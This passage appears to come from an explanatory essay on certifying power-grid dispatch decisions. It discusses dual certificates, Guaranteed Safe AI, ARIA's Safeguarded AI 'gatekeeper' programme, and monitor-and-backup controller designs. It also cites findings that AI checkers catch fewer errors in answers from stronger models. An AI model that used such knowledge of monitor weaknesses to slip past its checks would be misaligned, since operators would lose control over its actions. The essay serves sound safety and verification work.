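| It is nearly the cheapest | One much cheaper feasible dispatch | Dual values in a linear model, perhaps nothing short otherwise |
| The prices support it | One generator that would earn more at another output | The best possible profit of each generator |
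| Load had to go unserved | One dispatch that serves everyone | Farkas weights in a linear model, perhaps nothing short otherwise |

Christiano's point about confirming flaws applies to every entry in the middle column. For example, a solver may take hours to find a cheaper dispatch, but checking it takes only one feasibility test and one sum of its costs.

His advice to send back unclear answers works well in a linear model. A sender with an optimal dispatch can always supply a certificate, because strong duality guarantees that one exists. An adversary gains nothing by sending false prices, though false grid data could still mislead the recipient.

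In AC networks and unit commitment, the same advice can lead an operator to reject the best solution. If an operator of the 30-bus system used bounds from the cone relaxation and rejected every dispatch with a gap above 1%, even the best dispatches would fail. For some networks, there may be no short proof that a dispatch is optimal. Wentworth's concern about claims that cover all alternatives is justified here even if nobody is trying to deceive the operator.

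Sometimes a proof is missing only because nobody saved it. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but anyone who discards the primes will find it hard to prove later that the product has exactly two prime factors. Something similar happens when researchers save a solver's dispatches as training data but discard its dual values, which could help prove that the dispatches are optimal.

Using a second AI as the checker is riskier than using a formula. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge each other's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The models were better at recognising correct answers when the problems were easy, and worse at catching errors when the answers came from stronger models. As AI improves, such a checker may let through a larger share of the remaining mistakes unless it improves as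 well. The bound formula for a linear dispatch works equally well whatever produced the dispatch, and the paper mentions dual certificates in convex optimisation as a case where checking is easy.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the grid

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending the pattern to AI systems that act in the physical world. Its framework combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model. In dispatch, the network equations would be the world model, the operating limits would be the specification, and the verifier would prove that the proposed outputs respect the limits.

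ARIA set up its Safeguarded AI programme to put this approach into practice. *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (ARIA, 2024) describes a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits, and gives balancing electricity grids as an example use.

One of its projects, described in the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, aims to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the grid through many learning agents. According to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, central dispatch can't handle millions of such devices, but a lack of safety guarantees keeps system operators from adopting the learned alternative.

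In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for the gatekeeper, because Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities soon. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. Ammann has moved the money into open-source tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs.

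The first applications are now in cybersecurity. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA gives the total budget as £59 million and invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The latest round's application deadline was 31 October 2026, with decisions due by 30 November. The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann still lists energy dispatch and transmission planning among possible later uses, but the programme has not announced a certified dispatch. The closest early idea was a verified firewall that Dalrymple suggested for the internet connections of power grids and other infrastructure. It could protect the data an operator receives but would not check the dispatch.

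This choice has some precedent. Ammann cites a US military research programme, HACMS, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert teams, including on a helicopter with people on board. The effort of writing such proofs grew quickly with the size of the system, and she hopes AI will make proofs practical for larger systems.

The thesis also discusses certificates that a system will settle down after a disturbance, which a power flow can't show. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state of the system, and if that number always falls, the system is stable. Suppose a controller reduces a frequency deviation x at a rate of 0.5x per second. Then x² changes at a rate of 2x × (−0.5x) = −x², which is negative unless x is zero. This proves, without simulations, that every deviation dies away.

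For a large grid with a neural controller, nobody is likely to find such a function by hand. Ammann suggests training another neural network to represent it and then checking the result, which should take far less work than finding it. But the function's value has to fall at every state in the operating range, so the check requires proving a property of a neural network over a whole region. The worst-case audits of dispatch networks required a similar proof, and the solver could not finish any of them on 1,354 buses.

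Critics doubt that formal models can describe the world well enough. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that a proof holds for symbols, not for the physical system they represent. He expects that for most serious threats from AI, nobody will be able to write an accurate enough model or measure the world's state precisely enough to use it. Ammann partly agrees. She writes that as proofs multiply, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, and she proposes monitoring whether new observations still fit the model.

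Formal models suit the grid well because engineers have used the same equations for decades and constantly measure the results. But a wrong reactance in a data file can still make an overloaded line look safe. A model of how a persuasive chatbot affects its users would be far less certain, and Dickson's objection is much stronger there.

### Trust, coverage and failed checks

The settings differ in who supplies the evidence, what the recipient still has to trust, how much of the real goal the check covers, and what happens after a failure:

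| Setting | Who supplies the certificate | What the recipient must trust | What the specification leaves out | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear dispatch | A solver or a second network | The bound formula and the grid data | Voltages, losses and often outages | A solver takes over |
| AC dispatch | A relaxation solver or a network | The power flow program, the relaxation and the grid data | The seconds after a disturbance | A repair or a solver may help, but a large gap can remain |
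| Unit commitment | A solver that covers the full problem | Usually the solver itself | Forecast errors, if demand is fixed | A solver needs more time |
| Lean proof | The AI or person who wrote it | The kernel, the axioms and the formal statement | Novelty and the written explanation | The result stays unproved |
| Code tests | Nobody, since passing tests is not a proof | The author of the tests | Every untested input | Someone revises the code or the tests |
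| Safeguarded AI, as planned | AI agents | The proof checker, the world model and the specification | Whatever the world model omits | A backup controller takes over |

Lean requires the least trust in software, because thousands of proofs share one small kernel that many people have examined. A dispatch checker can be even shorter than that kernel, but it depends on tens of thousands of measured values. Optimality checks for unit commitment are weaker in practice than they need to be, because users rarely get the solver's search tree.

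Mathematicians can leave a result unproved for years, but a grid operator needs a new dispatch within five minutes. A failed check is therefore useful only if another method can produce a dispatch in time. A conventional solver is fast enough for linear dispatch, but not for the line-switching decisions in the wildfire example.

The backup also has to take over early enough. Ammann describes systems in which a monitor switches from the main controller to a backup, and a proof covers the monitor, controller and backup together. On a grid, a dispatch can pass every test for the present hour and still leave a generator's output too low to ramp up to the level needed in the next hour, as with G2 in the two-bus example. If the check fails only then, even a perfect solver has to shed load.
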